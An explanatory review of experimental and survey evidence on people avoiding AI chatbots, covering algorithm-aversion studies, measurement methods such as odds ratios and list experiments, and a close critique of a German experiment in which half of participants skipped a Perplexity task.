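# Whether people avoid AI-assisted services, and why: the experimental and survey evidence

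## What counts as avoiding AI and how it is measured

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a system that answers in dialogue, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or the bot on a bank's or airline's help page. People can usually get the same thing done in an older way, through a search engine, a call-centre worker, a recruiter, a counsellor or a doctor, and many who could use a chatbot do that instead. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have run experiments and surveys to find out how many do so, and why.

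Studies of whether people avoid AI-assisted services seem to contradict each other. In some, most people refuse AI, in others most prefer it, and in a few the sample is evenly divided. Part of the disagreement is real, since asking for a refund is unlike asking for comfort. Much of it arises because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

*Opting out of generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski) defines avoidance as deliberately refusing or giving up on a chatbot despite having both the opportunity and a reason to use it. Someone with no internet connection or no question to ask therefore counts as a non-user rather than an avoider. Non-use is very common. The paper cites a large Japanese survey in which the most common reasons for not using AI were that it was "not necessary" (39.5%) and that people did not know how to use it (18.5%). Of these two reasons,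 only not knowing how comes close to avoidance.

Journalists often count people who haven't used AI as avoiding it. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is a Fortune article on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. It added the 33% of workers who had never used AI to the 54% who had bypassed their AI tools, and counted all of them as avoiders or rejecters. Some of that 33% may never have had access to an AI tool.

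Having a low opinion of AI is different from avoiding it. Many people complain about their bank's chatbot but use it every week because it is quicker. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two motives for refusing an algorithm: a belief that it is less able, and a dislike of choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. Better information can correct a mistaken belief but will probably do little to change a dislike.

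A person can also consult an AI and then mostly ignore its answer. Researchers measure this with "weight on advice". The participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and estimates again. The weight is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If you guess that a man weighs 143 pounds, hear an estimate of 163, and change your answer to 153, you have moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds, so your weight on advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it fully scores 1. Someone who scores 0.1 has discounted the AI but has still used it. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people's preference for a human or an algorithmic adviser did not predict whether or how they used the advice, so one measure cannot replace the other.

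Avoidance includes sensible choices as well as poor ones, so a customer who walks away from a useless bot has still avoided it. The narrower term algorithm aversion means preferring a person's judgement or service even when the machine does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite, giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine.

### Two experiments from before the chatbots

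Both terms come from research on statistical forecasting done years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They used each applicant's record (test scores, interview, work experience and so on) to forecast how well the student had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 forecasts with the true results, seeing the model's forecasts, their own, or both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose once whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

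Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet those who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in a task about airline passenger numbers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and a person forecast saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least willing to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

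The shift could be modest, though. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, which is still a majority.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Half read that the advice came from other participants and half that it came from an algorithm. The average weight on advice was 0.30 for the human label and 0.45 for the algorithm label. The gap also appeared when people forecast the pop charts and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 academic researchers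 to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted aversion.

The two papers are compatible. Logg's participants were not shown any record of the algorithm's mistakes, and Dietvorst's control groups, which had seen no forecasts, leaned towards the model or divided about evenly. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it does not claim.

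Results also depend on whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person or oneself. When Logg's team reran the airline task without showing any past forecasts, 88% of participants chose to tie their bonus to the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably a preference for one's own judgment.

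People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the guesses of 314 other people. The accurate choice was to adopt its answer outright, a weight of 1, but participants gave it a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for a single person's answer.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. The machines in these experiments produced a number, and participants could not question them or ask for another answer. A chatbot writes fluently on almost any subject and makes errors that a forecasting formula cannot, and its users already have experience with it.

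### Six ways of measuring avoidance

The cheapest method is self-report, in which a pollster asks people whether they have used a chatbot and counts those who say no. With a good sample, the results can describe a whole country, which laboratory results cannot, and a follow-up question can collect reasons. But without that follow-up, the count includes people who lacked access or had nothing to ask, as well as those who avoided the chatbot.

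People may also answer untruthfully. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a threat to survey and experimental data generally. Surveys of AI use in the same setting have produced estimates up to 40 percentage points apart, which prompted Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas to look for this bias among 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in *Underreporting of AI use*. They asked students about their own use and then about their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with 90% for their peers. Undergraduates who were shown these results in a second survey mostly attributed the gap to shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. Interviews with 19 computing students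 in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) fit that explanation, with students describing how they closed tabs and dimmed their screens so that others would not see.

The 30-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. As The Hechinger Report points out, students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The wording may also matter. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas describes asking students to think of "a representative friend". If 60 in 100 students use AI, the representative student is a user, so honest, well-informed respondents who read the question that way will answer yes, and 90 per cent could say yes without anyone lying.

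A list experiment avoids some of this problem. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, without anyone having to admit to it individually. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this technique with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as direct questions had revealed. Cheating is much more shameful than ordinary use, so the correction for ordinary use is presumably smaller. It may also change direction with the setting, because students who are ashamed of using AI may hide it, which makes avoidance look more common than it is, while employees whose managers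 push AI have a reason to claim use that never happened.

Stated preference is what people say they would choose when nothing depends on their answer, such as whether they would rather have a person or an algorithm make a decision. Researchers can measure it for services that do not exist yet and for situations too dangerous to stage. *In Praise of Computation* found that people divided about equally between humans and algorithms across varied settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, while many others did not, so the split depends partly on how much the question explains. Hypothetical choices also leave out waiting, fees and the time lost when a service fails. The evidence conflicts on whether this makes people seem more or less hostile to AI than they are. In the studies pooled by *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), resistance shrinks as designs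 become more realistic, but in those pooled by *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), people favour AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

In an incentivised choice, participants bear the consequences of what they pick. Dietvorst used a bonus in an early example, and participants who turned the model down earned less on average. The choice is therefore good evidence of what people will do when avoiding the model costs them that much.

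Small changes in how participants are paid for accuracy affect the result. In one of Dietvorst's studies, participants who earned a dollar for forecasting within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than those whose pay depended on their average error. The easier target seems to have made people more confident in themselves, while their confidence in the model stayed about the same. How participants make the decision may matter as much. Studies of how people react to feedback on forecasts have reached opposite conclusions, and *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, by Harvey and De Baets, examines whether this is because some researchers had people choose a forecaster while others measured how far they followed advice.

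Some participants drop out before making the choice. In Dietvorst's larger airline study, 187 participants did so, about 15% of those who had passed the opening check on reading instructions, and the analysis covers the 1,036 who remained. Participants who stay are volunteers for paid online tasks, and Ulloa and colleagues note that members of online panels tend to be more at ease with technology and more interested in money than the general public.

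Researchers can measure the preference by how long people will wait for a person. They offer a chatbot at once or a person after a delay, vary the delay, and record where people switch. Someone who will wait four minutes for a person but not eight values the person at between four and eight minutes of waiting, a figure a company can compare with the cost of staff. The measure gives little information about why people wait. They may dislike talking to software, or they may expect the chatbot to fail and send them to the back of the same queue. Researchers call the second reluctance gatekeeper aversion, and it would apply to an unhelpful human receptionist too. Staged waits can also be more burdensome than ordinary ones, because participants sit in front of a locked screen while a customer on hold can make dinner.

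Refusal after assignment measures avoidance without offering participants a choice. Researchers randomly assign people to a task that requires a chatbot and count those who quit or fail to do it. The measure is differential attrition, in which more people drop out of one arm of a study than another. Experimenters usually regard this as a flaw because it biases the comparison. The method counts people whom the other experiments lose, and it doesn't rely on participants admitting that they avoid AI.

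A major weakness of using drop-out to measure avoidance is that people abandon online tasks for many reasons, such as boredom or a broken link. A drop-out rate of 40% on a chatbot task means very little unless we know the rate on a similar task without a chatbot. In the German experiment by Ulloa and colleagues, about half of participants avoided the chatbot task, but just under a third avoided a web search task, so not all of the avoidance can be attributed to the chatbot.

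Researchers usually report this kind of comparison as an odds ratio. If 10 of 20 people quit a chatbot task, the odds of quitting are 10 to 10, or 1. If 5 of another 20 people quit a search task, the odds are 5 to 15, or one third. The odds ratio is 1 divided by one third, which is 3. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and one below 1 would mean that people were less likely to quit the chatbot task.

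An odds ratio of 3 can mean that only twice as many people quit, as in this example, where 50% quit against 25%. It means about three times as many only when quitting is rare, as with 3 quitters in 100 against 1 in 100. The same ratio can describe a service that half its users quit or one that almost nobody quits, so it needs to be reported with the raw percentages.

The 3 also needs a margin of error. With 20 people in each group, its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 200 in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2 and 4.6.

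Finally, some studies use logs of real behaviour, such as web-tracking records, search queries or a company's own chat transcripts. The people in these logs are not performing for a researcher or relying on memory. Ulloa and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that used such data to examine how people's backgrounds relate to their adoption of chatbots. One tracked German users' visits to ChatGPT through their digital traces, and the other used Bing searches about ChatGPT as a proxy for its use across the United States.

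Usage logs show what people did but almost never what they turned down. A household with no recorded chatbot visits may have refused to use chatbots, had no need for them, or used them on a phone that wasn't tracked. People who agree to install tracking software are also a self-selected group. The exception is a log from a service that offers both a chatbot and a human agent on one screen, where a click on "speak to an agent" records a refusal by someone with a problem to solve.

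### One group, three rates

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge even when everyone is honest and nobody changes their mind. A phone company offers its customers a chatbot and a staffed helpline. Of 100 customers, 20 are set against the chatbot, 45 would rather have a person but not if it means waiting ten minutes, and 35 are content with the chatbot. Three researchers study all 100. The first asks whether they have used the chatbot in the past month, and the second asks which service they would prefer. The third offers them a choice, when they have a real fault on the line, between the chatbot now and a person in ten minutes.

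| Invented customers | Number | Did not use the chatbot last month | Say they prefer a person | Wait ten minutes for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set against the chatbot | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Prefer a person, but not at that price | 45 | 18 | 45 | 0 |
| Content with the chatbot | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 65 | 20 |

The avoidance rate is 40%, 65% or 20%, depending on the measure. The 40 non-users are a poor guide to the 20 firm refusers, because they include ten contented customers whose phones worked all month and exclude eight refusers who used the chatbot on a Sunday, when the helpline was shut. The 20% figure can also change with the wait for a person. If the company hires staff and cuts the wait to two minutes, and 25 of the middle group now think a person is worth waiting for, the rate under the third measure rises from 20% to 45%, even though nobody's opinion of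 the chatbot has changed.

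## A German experiment in which half of those assigned a chatbot did not use it

In September 2023, three researchers were studying how online search affects political attitudes when the company that supplied their participants warned them about dropouts. Many of the people told to ask a chatbot about an energy law were leaving the survey. Ulloa and colleagues wrote a separate paper about these dropouts, published in Telematics and Informatics in January 2026. Because they had asked everyone about chatbots before giving out the tasks, they knew far more about the people who left than experimenters usually do.

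### The three tasks

The participants were 1,636 German-speaking residents of Germany aged 25 to 64, all members of an online panel run by the market-research firm Bilendi. They first rated chatbots for usefulness, ease of use, trustworthiness and other qualities, with a picture of ChatGPT to show what the word meant. Each then received one of three tasks at random, all about the Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz, Germany's renewable energy law.

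The control group (458 people) was asked to think about the law's pros and cons and write down an opinion. The search group (444) was asked to look the law up online and paste in links to what they found. The chatbot group (734) was asked to follow a link to Perplexity, a conversational search service that cites web pages, question it about the law and paste in a link to the conversation. Ulloa and colleagues chose Perplexity because it required no account, drew on current web sources and provided a link to each conversation. Only 37 of the 1,636 participants had used it before.

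At first, everyone had to spend five minutes on the task before they could continue the survey. When the panel company reported that people were dropping out, the researchers removed this timer for the chatbot group only. They also recruited extra people for that group to replace those who left, which is why it is the largest.

### What counted as avoidance

The study defined avoiders differently in each group. In the control group, they were people who wrote something unrelated to the law or left during the task. In the search group, they were people who gave no links, pasted in something irrelevant, or left. In the chatbot group, they were people who did not supply a valid Perplexity link. The survey would not continue without one, so they all left and gave up their payment.

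| Task | People | Left the survey | Stayed without doing the task | Avoided, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an opinion | 458 | 8 | 69 | 77 (16.8%) |
| Search the web | 444 | 60 | 77 | 137 (30.9%) |
| Ask Perplexity | 734 | 374 | not possible | 374 (51.0%) |

The odds of avoidance were 374 to 360 (1.04) in the chatbot group and 137 to 307 (0.45) in the search group, for an odds ratio of 2.3. Ulloa and colleagues report 2.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.75 to 2.99. For their figure, they gave some participants more weight than others so that the sample's mix of ages, genders and education levels resembled Germany's. The share of people who avoided the task was about 1.65 times as high in the chatbot group as in the search group.

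If 31% of the chatbot group would also have skipped a web search, then about 227 of the 374 people who did not use the chatbot would have skipped either tool. The other 147 or so, a fifth of the chatbot group, would have been avoiding the chatbot itself. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the headline figure of 51%.

The rules for the two groups differed in two ways that could bias this comparison in opposite directions. People in the chatbot group who failed to supply a link lost their payment, while 77 people in the search group did not do the task and carried on with the survey. If the search group had faced the same penalty, some of the 77 would probably have found a link. Avoidance in that group would then have been between 13.5%, the share who left, and 30.9%, so the gap between the two groups would have been wider.

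However, searchers could submit a link to any relevant page as proof, while the chatbot group had to submit a Perplexity link. Someone who read Perplexity's answer but couldn't work out how to share it therefore counts as an avoider, as does someone who asked ChatGPT instead. Ulloa and colleagues do not report how many of the 374 opened Perplexity before leaving. Their definition of avoidance requires a deliberate refusal, but their measure cannot distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt.

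### Education, age and gender

Avoidance was highest among the least educated. Ulloa and colleagues sorted participants into four education levels, from elementary school to a university degree. In the chatbot group, 61 of the 82 people at the lowest level (about 74%) avoided the task. With so few people, the margin of error runs from about 64% to 83%.

The researchers tested whether avoidance fell more steeply with education in each online group than in the control group, where it hardly changed. They report the comparison as an odds ratio, where 1 means the same slope as in the control group and a smaller number means a steeper fall. The ratio was 0.34 for the chatbot group and 0.36 for the search group.

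Less educated participants were more likely to avoid either online task. Ulloa and colleagues describe the slope as steeper for the chatbot and suggest that the novelty of the technology adds to a general reluctance among less educated people to use technology, but the two figures are nearly identical and both have wide confidence intervals (0.17 to 0.68 and 0.16 to 0.80). The experiment therefore provides little evidence that education matters more for a chatbot than for a search engine.

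The education result also weakened when the researchers let the effects of age and gender differ between the groups as well. In their main weighted model, the slope for education in the chatbot group shrank by about 30% and just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = .056 in the text, .053 in the appendix). It stayed significant without weights (p = .006) and under a second weighting method (p = .024). Age and gender probably explain some of the apparent effect of education.

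Older people avoided both online tasks more often, to a similar degree. Ulloa and colleagues say they could have made much the same argument about age, but concentrated on education because policy can do something about it. Gender was the only trait whose link to avoidance differed between the chatbot and the search engine. In the same weighted model, women's odds of avoiding the chatbot were a little over twice those of comparable men, while men and women avoided the search task about equally.

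### Prior use

The researchers counted participants as prior users if they had used any chatbot in the previous six months, and 43% had. The share rose from 28% at the lowest level of education to 61% among graduates.

The table comparing avoiders with everyone else swaps the sizes of its two chatbot columns. It lists 374 people as having done the task and 360 as having avoided it, but these numbers should be reversed, because the 207 prior users who did the task are 57.5% of 360 and the 113 who avoided it are 30.2% of 374. The corrected table can be used to calculate how often prior users and everyone else avoided the task.

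| | Write an opinion | Search the web | Ask Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot | 17% (33 of 192) | 19% (38 of 195) | 35% (113 of 320) |
| Had not used one | 17% (44 of 266) | 40% (99 of 249) | 63% (261 of 414) |

In the chatbot group, people who had not used ChatGPT before avoided the task almost twice as often as prior users. They also avoided the web search twice as often, though having used ChatGPT is unlikely to make someone more willing to use a search engine. Prior use in 2023 was probably in large part a sign of being comfortable online, so the gap in the chatbot group is weak evidence that trying a chatbot makes people more willing to use one again.

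Both rows still show a reluctance specific to the chatbot. The odds of skipping the Perplexity task were about 2.3 times the odds of skipping the web search among people who had already used chatbots, and about 2.6 times among the rest.

Experiments that give people experience with an AI, which a later section covers, are a better test of whether use reduces avoidance.

### Do people's beliefs about chatbots explain the pattern?

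Less educated people trusted chatbots less and thought them less useful, harder to use and less fun. Education might therefore matter only because it is associated with these beliefs. To check, Ulloa and colleagues used the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT2), a standard model of why people take up new technology.

Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, built UTAUT2 to explain why consumers use a product when no employer requires it. It has seven ingredients:

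- performance expectancy, or how useful people think the technology is
- effort expectancy, or how easy they think it is
- social influence, or whether people who matter to them think they should use it
- facilitating conditions, or whether they have the resources and support to use it
- hedonic motivation, or how much fun it is
- price value, or whether the benefits are worth the cost
- habit, or how automatic using it has become

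These factors shape a person's intention to use the technology. Intention, habit and facilitating conditions then shape actual use, and age, gender and experience strengthen or weaken some of these links. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the model on 1,512 mobile internet users, recording their use four months after the first survey. The model accounted for 74% of the variation in intention and 52% in use.

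Researchers have applied the model widely and often loosely. In *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, Blut, Chong and colleagues pooled 1,935 samples and criticized most studies for testing only part of the theory. They also recommended adding four predictors, including the user's education.

Ulloa and colleagues left out price value, added education, and measured social influence, habit and intention with one question each. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once and can combine related survey questions into a single underlying quantity. Theirs has two main parts:

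- intention to use chatbots depends on usefulness, ease, social influence, facilitating conditions, fun, habit, age, gender, education and prior use
- the tendency to avoid the task depends on intention, facilitating conditions, habit, age, gender, education and prior use

The software estimates a coefficient for each item on the right, and a person avoids the task when the tendency passes a threshold. The researchers put the predictors on a common scale so that the coefficients can be compared. For the chatbot group, the largest in absolute size were age (0.32), education (−0.23), being a woman (0.22), prior use (−0.20) and facilitating conditions (−0.19). The education coefficient means roughly that if one person has an even chance of avoiding the task, an otherwise similar person who is one standard deviation more educated has about a 40% chance.

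Education therefore still predicted avoidance after the model allowed for what people thought of chatbots. The coefficient stayed between −0.22 and −0.26 in every version of the model, whether or not it included prior use, but some versions fit the data poorly. Without the terms that let one factor alter another's effect, the model scored 0.78 on a common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.9. The full model met that minimum and accounted for about 35% of the variation in avoidance.

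Before the task, participants rated how far they agreed that they intended to use chatbots in future. Once the model included the other factors, this rating had no detectable effect on whether they avoided Perplexity a few minutes later (−0.08). Education had almost no direct link to intention (0.01) but a clear one to behaviour. Among people with similar beliefs about chatbots, a survey question about their plans would have shown no difference by education, yet the less educated were more likely to leave when they had to use one.

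UTAUT2 is an imperfect fit here because Venkatesh and colleagues designed it for people who choose freely, over months, whether to use a technology. Ulloa's participants received an instruction and a payment for following it, so the outcome to explain was whether they would comply with one request.

### Why trust dropped out

The researchers then checked education against a different set of rivals using LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make the prediction error as small as possible. LASSO minimises

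prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

where the βs are the coefficients and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Because every coefficient adds to the total, a predictor survives only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs, and the others shrink to exactly zero. To choose λ, the researchers split the participants into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

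The researchers gave the procedure 13 candidate variables, including trust, anxiety, optimism and pessimism about AI. It kept age, gender, education and prior use under both penalties they tried. It sometimes kept optimism, pessimism and general worry about AI with tiny coefficients, but none was significant in the follow-up regression. The coefficients for trust and anxiety shrank to zero.

People who did the Perplexity task averaged 3.8 on a seven-point trust scale, while those who avoided it averaged 3.1. The score combines two questions, on whether people felt secure relying on a chatbot for right answers and whether they were confident that it worked well. LASSO's result means only that trust added no further predictive power once age, gender, education and prior use were in the model. When predictors overlap, LASSO tends to keep one and discard the others. If using a chatbot builds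 trust and trust leads to more use, a model that includes prior use will hide much of trust's contribution. The experiment is therefore not evidence that trust does not matter.

Trust does not seem to have been the biggest difference between people who used the chatbot and those who did not. They differed more in whether they felt they had the knowledge and resources to use a chatbot (4.9 against 3.7) and in how easy they expected it to be (4.8 against 3.8). The same gaps appeared in the search group, where people who skipped the web search also felt less able to use a chatbot (3.5 against 4.8). Anxiety about chatbots hardly differed.

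Ulloa and colleagues say some people may have been rejecting the companies and politics behind chatbots. They add that such concerns are more common among highly educated people, who avoided the chatbot least in this experiment. Low confidence with online tools fits the results better.

### Was it the chatbot that drove people away?

The researchers acknowledge that they formed their hypotheses after seeing the drop-out. A gap of 20 percentage points in groups this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But researchers write papers about drop-out mainly when it is unusually high, so 51% is probably near the top of the range that similar experiments would produce.

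A more serious objection is that the chatbot task may have been harder. Ulloa and colleagues reply that it was easier, since chatbot participants had illustrated instructions and only had to click a link, type a question and copy an address, while searchers had to open a search engine, choose among results and manage several tabs. They also tested the procedure in advance, checked it regularly and received no reports of technical problems.

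This is only partly convincing. A task with fewer steps can still be more daunting if the steps are unfamiliar, and people on an online panel search the web routinely, but almost none of them had used Perplexity. People who abandon a survey also have little reason to write in and explain. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask participants about difficulty or frustration, so they cannot separate reluctance to use AI from reluctance to use an unfamiliar website.

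The timer is a smaller problem. Ulloa and colleagues report that removing it did not reduce avoidance. The unweighted estimates in their preprint's appendix imply that about 45% of the chatbot group avoided the task while the timer was running and about 54% after it was removed. The researchers suggest that the keenest panel members answer first and later ones are less motivated. If so, avoidance should have risen in every group, but by the same estimates it fell in the control group, from about 19% to 15%, and barely changed in the search group.

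The researchers also say that the timer's effect did not differ between groups. However, it differed significantly between the chatbot and control groups in the unweighted model (p = .038), though not in either weighted version (p = .150 and .169). The timer cannot explain the high avoidance, because avoidance was higher without it.

Avoidance was probably lower in this panel than it would be among Germans in general, because its members tend to be more at ease with technology. They were a couple of years ahead of the country in using AI. In September 2023, 43% of the participants had used a chatbot in the past six months, while *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports that about 44% of the German population had tried generative AI by 2026.

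### Would it happen with a newer chatbot?

In 2023 Perplexity ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which later models have far surpassed. The model's age matters less here because people who left without opening Perplexity never saw how good its answers were. People's growing familiarity with chatbots is the bigger change. If using a chatbot makes people more willing to use one again, avoidance would fall from 51% towards the 35% seen among prior users as more people tried them. But those who had tried one by September 2023 were early adopters, and people who have started since may be less keen.

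No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer system. In the closest experiments, which asked people to talk to an AI and reported how many left, a far smaller share left.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports two studies in which an AI discussed conspiracy beliefs with participants, and under 3% of those who started left before the end. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy with a chatbot, and some of them first read a warning that it would try to persuade them. Between 6% and 8% left, including people who quit before the chat began. Five of the 1,025 people who reached the warning left while it was on the screen.

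In studies that compared an AI with something else, dropout was not always higher with the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four studies that lost 3.5% to 5% of their participants. In the two where losses differed between groups, fewer people left the AI than left a human persuader. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks, and 28 dropped out, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group.

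*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that dropout differed between groups. Thirty-two people left a conversation in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory, three left an AI conversation on an irrelevant subject, and none left a group that read a list of information. The people who left trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed. They seem to have objected to the argument or tired of it, so it would be a mistake to treat every departure as a rejection of AI.

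Most of these studies count losses from a later point, so they do not refute the German result. *Just the Facts* counts only people who had already begun the treatment, whereas Ulloa's participants left when they received the task. Taking part in *Just the Facts* was also technically simpler, because the survey software fetched the AI's messages and nobody had to visit another site and bring back a link. Even there, 8 of the 26 people who left the second study did so after the first attempt to fetch a message had failed. The comparison suggests that asking people to talk to an AI does not by itself make half of them leave, and that the unfamiliar site and the compulsory link account for a good part of the 51%.

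### What the losses mean for other studies of AI

The 360 people who finished the chatbot task were better educated, more experienced with chatbots and more trusting of them than the group that began it, so a study of the finishers alone would have had an unrepresentative sample. The least educated make up 18.9% of Germans in this age range but were 11.2% of the people who received the task. Only 21 of those 82 people completed it, and those 21 were about 6% of the finishers. People who had used chatbots before were 44% of the group at the start and 58% at the end.

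This is self-selection bias, and it undermines the main advantage of an experiment. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment. If half of one group leaves and almost nobody leaves another, the groups are no longer comparable. If Ulloa and colleagues had then tested whether Perplexity changed people's views of the energy law, they would have been comparing keen chatbot users with a broader mix of people.

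Researchers can limit the distortion from dropout when few participants leave. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* keeps the people who left in its main analysis and assumes that the treatment did nothing for them. It also uses a check called Lee bounds, which removes the most extreme results from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have kept the same share. This shows how far dropout could have distorted the results at worst, and the study's main findings still held. The German experiment kept 49% of the chatbot group and 98% of the control group, so the same check would discard about half of the remaining control participants, and few findings would hold up.

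The bias can also be in the opposite direction. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, paid experienced software developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without, to measure how much time AI saved. A growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study was losing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so METR considers its estimate of the time saved too low.

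The people missing at the end of the German experiment were those least comfortable with chatbots, while those missing from METR's were the most attached to AI. In both cases, an average over the remaining participants describes a narrower group than the researchers set out to study. Many experiments on AI recruit volunteers who know in advance that they will be using it, so some of the people who would have quit the Konstanz survey never sign up and are not counted in any drop-out figure.

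## Choosing between a chatbot and a search engine

Ulloa and colleagues gave each participant one tool, so those who did not want to use Perplexity could only leave the study and give up their payment. Outside an experiment, people with a question can usually use either a chatbot or a search engine, and many use both. They lose no money by choosing the search engine, so that choice is weaker evidence that they dislike chatbots than leaving a paid study is.

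### Using both

Most people who use a chatbot every day also use a search engine every day. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google. The analysis covers 173 of them, of whom 113 used both tools daily and 60 used Google daily and ChatGPT weekly or monthly. Only nine people used ChatGPT daily and Google less often, and the study excluded them because they were too few to analyse.

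The 60 are not chatbot avoiders, because the researchers recruited only people who had used ChatGPT and removed eight who said they never used it. The survey therefore compares frequent users with occasional ones. All but nine of the occasional users could name a reason to prefer ChatGPT. The design feature they liked most was the absence of ads.

The two groups trusted Google about equally (4.2 and 4.0 on a five-point scale), but the people who used both services daily trusted ChatGPT much more than the occasional ChatGPT users did (4.3 against 3.5). When they had to pick the one they trusted more, 58% of the daily users picked ChatGPT and 83% of the occasional users picked Google.

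People who trust ChatGPT more use it more, but a single survey cannot show whether trust or use came first. The pattern also does not hold across age groups. People aged 18 to 30 used ChatGPT most and those over 55 used it least, yet the over-55s trusted it more (4.1 against 3.8). The age groups are small and trust was measured with one question, so this is only a hint that things other than trust also affect use.

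Yazan and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, even if it is sometimes wrong. Daily users of both leaned towards yes (3.5) and the others towards no (2.4). They interpret this as a difference in willingness to give up accuracy for convenience. But the question combines two claims, so someone who finds Google easier would disagree with it whatever they thought about accuracy.

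Behaviour is better evidence. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, put a web search and a chatbot side by side on one screen and gave 22 people four health questions each, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. People used only the web search in 26 of the 88 sessions (30%), only the chatbot in 17 (19%) and both in 45.

Eight participants switched from the search engine to the chatbot, 12 times in all, because the search results had not helped. People rarely switched the other way out of dissatisfaction, since the chatbot always produced an answer. Some went back to the search engine to check the chatbot's answers.

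Participants who used only the chatbot began more confident of the answer than those who used both (3.5 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale). They may have wanted to quickly confirm something they half knew. Participants tried to verify the answer in only one of the 17 chatbot-only sessions.

Most of these participants were young and well educated, and the researchers recruited them through a German university. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources, whereas current chatbots search the web and cite pages, which removes one reason for going back to a search engine. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) interpret the study as showing that people who saw the chatbot's strengths were more inclined to use it in later tasks. That would fit the lower avoidance among prior users in Germany, but the study observed 22 people and had no comparison group.

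### Who checks the chatbot's answer

Checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine is a milder step than avoiding the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied when people do this by asking 199 people six multiple-choice questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, such as which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, and the tempting wrong one was French Guiana, a territory rather than a country.

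Each question came with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random. Some participants, chosen at random, had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

Participants could message the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 and could search the web. They could also press a button for Google results without an AI summary, or go anywhere else online. A browser extension they had agreed to install recorded the web addresses they visited while answering.

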